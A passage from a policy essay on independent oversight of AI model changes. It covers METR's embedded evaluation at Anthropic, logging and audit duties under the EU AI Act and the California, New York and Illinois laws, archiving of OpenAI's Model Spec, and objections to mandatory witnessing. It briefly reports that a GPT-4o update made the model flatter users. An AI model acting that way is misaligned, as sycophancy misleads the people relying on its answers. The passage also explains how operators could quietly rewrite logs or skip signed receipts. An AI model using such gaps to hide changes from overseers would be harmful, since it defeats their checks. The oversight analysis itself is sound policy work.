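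METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) uses a sensible compromise. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text. Readers have to take such findings on trust, but they can tell which findings these are.

Anthropic still chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for the state and a bank can't dismiss them. Making the same request of several companies at once is a partial remedy, because a refusal then stands out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a voluntary pilot of this kind, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided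 their most capable internal models.

### What the law asks for

A legal duty could settle which witnesses get access and what they see, but current laws mostly require operators to keep records or publish reports about themselves.

| Law | Duties apply from | What the operator must do | Must an outsider see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Build high-risk systems that log events automatically | No, but authorities can demand the logs |
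| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish changes to its safety framework, and a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish its safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus hire an independent auditor every year | Only as far as the yearly audit requires |

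Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. These include events that help identify a substantial modification, the EU's legal test for changes that need a new assessment. The provider must keep the logs for at least six months and hand them over if an authority gives reasons for wanting them. It must also describe relevant changes in its technical documentation, which it keeps for ten years. The earlier date in the table applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as screening job applicants, and the later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

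None of this requires a hash, a tree head or a witness, so a provider could rewrite its log before handing it over. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the developer of a logging tool on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, argues that a log is of little use unless a stranger can verify it without trusting the operator. That is good engineering advice, but the post goes too far in claiming that the Act already requires it. The tool numbers its signed receipts so that a missing one leaves a gap, but no gap appears if the operator never issues a receipt for an action and gives the next number to the next action.

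An outsider must see some substantial modifications, because an outside body carries out the new assessment for certain products. For most of the uses on the Act's own list, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

In California, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore guarantees that the public can see changes to the framework, but for changes to the model the public has only the company's own report. New York's law takes a similar approach, and neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

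If these laws had been in force when Grok's system prompt was edited in May 2025, xAI could probably have complied with them without mentioning the edit. The edit didn't change any safety framework, and one instruction about a political topic probably wouldn't make a model "substantially modified".

### The Illinois audit

Illinois goes further by requiring a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor needs technical expertise and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. Carahsoft, a software distributor, says the auditor may not have a financial interest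 in the developer. Carahsoft also says that a summary and a redacted report become public within 30 days and go to the state's attorney general.

These rules deal reasonably well with what the auditor sees and what the public learns. Because the attorney general receives a copy of the report, a bad one may have consequences. The main weakness is that the developer hires and pays the auditor, and can presumably choose another the following year. Ordinary company audits have the same problem. A public body that assigned auditors and paid them from a levy on developers would remove much of this weakness.

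Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden writes that it covers the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Act as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on safety frameworks. If the second, narrower reading is right, the auditor checks whether the company kept the promises in its own framework. She wouldn't have to check that the version in the safety report is the one answering patients, unless the company promised that in the framework.

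A willing company could write into its framework that outside witnesses will sign a hash of every new version. The yearly audit would then have to cover that promise, and the auditor would report any failure to keep it.

### Changes to published rules

Changes are much easier to witness when they are made to a public document. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The guidance now follows five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and OpenAI dropped much of its detailed advice on style. Anyone who had saved the old page could compare the two versions and see every difference.

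A volunteer who archives such pages does well on all four questions. The company doesn't pay her, she sees what every other reader sees, and she needs nobody's permission to publish a comparison. The company can't replace her with a more cooperative archivist, because anyone else can save the page too.

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages, and Open Terms Archive records changes to the terms of online services. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks AI companies' published commitments. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a set of voluntary commitments made to the Biden administration, and TechCrunch reported the removal. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments. The archived copies prove that the text disappeared, but they can't show whether anything else at the company changed.

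Split views can also occur in archiving, because a website can show different text to visitors in different countries. Two archivists in different places can detect this by comparing hashes of what they received. They should also keep their own copies, since a website's owner can ask the Wayback Machine to exclude its pages. OpenAI has also published the Model Spec on GitHub, where each saved version includes a hash of the one before. As with any hash chain, this protects the history only if someone else has kept an earlier copy.

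None of this is evidence about a model. If a hundred archivists saved the Model Spec on 28 and 30 October, and their copies matched within each day but differed between the two, they would have proved beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI changed the document. The manifest of the model behind ChatGPT could still have been identical on both days, since editing a web page doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI says it is exploring ways to train models on the reasons behind the principles, so the new text may influence later models, but an outsider would need evidence of that training to verify it.

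The model can also change while the document stays the same. When the April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering to its users, the Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. A reader who followed only the document would have seen no change that week and would have misunderstood how ChatGPT was behaving.

The document is still useful as a standard. Once archivists have recorded what OpenAI promised on a given date, testers can compare the model's answers with that text, and the company can't later claim it promised something weaker.

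### The case against mandatory witnessing

Making companies submit to witnesses has a price, and people who understand the industry have raised serious objections to it.

Tech Jack Solutions reports that CCIA, a technology trade group, opposed the Illinois audit requirement, arguing that no credible body of independent auditors yet exists. The objection has some merit, because if the law requires a signature and only a few qualified people can give one, companies will turn to less qualified people. But few firms will train auditors before anyone has to hire them. Illinois left about a year and a half between passing the law and the first audits, and limited the requirement to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

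The cost also depends on what the witness has to do. Hashing and cosigning take so little computing that even a small company could afford to submit the hash of each new manifest to several witnesses. Hiring experts to judge whether the new version is safe costs far more, so it makes sense to require this only of the largest developers.

A similar distinction applies to trade secrets. A witness that signs tree heads sees almost none of them, but an evaluator needs to see much more. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, in a report NDTV carried, that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks. No cryptographic method fully removes this conflict between secrecy and evaluation. Illinois lets the auditor see the full text while the public gets a redacted version. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*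 notes that developers must keep the unredacted information for five years, so a regulator who doubts a redaction can still check the original.

Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own that it considers near misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group got any sensitive information.

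If the law made a few auditors responsible for every leading developer, someone who broke into one auditor might get the secrets of several companies. METR already has roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The usual precaution is to keep the material on the developer's own systems, and METR's staff at Anthropic work on the company's hardware. This protects the files better than sending them to METR would, but a bribed or careless evaluator can still reveal what she remembers. If a witness receives only hashes, the only thing it holds that is worth stealing is its signing key.

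The last objection is that witnessing creates false comfort. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so some things will go unreviewed. Outsiders may still stop worrying when they hear that METR is inside the laboratory. In the same article, John Strand, who owns a security company, calls the arrangement the best news of the week and hopes it becomes standard.

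Both can be right, because the six people will probably find things no outsider would have found, while the public overestimates what they have checked. Gyges goes further and writes that offering METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That is hard to reconcile with reviews in which METR called the company's evidence inadequate, although few people read past a review's statement that the risk is low.

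A legal duty could make this worse. When a signature is optional, people may ask why a company wanted one and what it covers, but a compulsory signature easily becomes a formality. The law could make signatures harder to market as endorsements by requiring every witness to state in a sentence or two what it examined, what it didn't check and what the operator withheld. For the hospital, an honest statement might read: "We received the hash of version 2 on 1 March. We did not test the model or confirm that it is in use."
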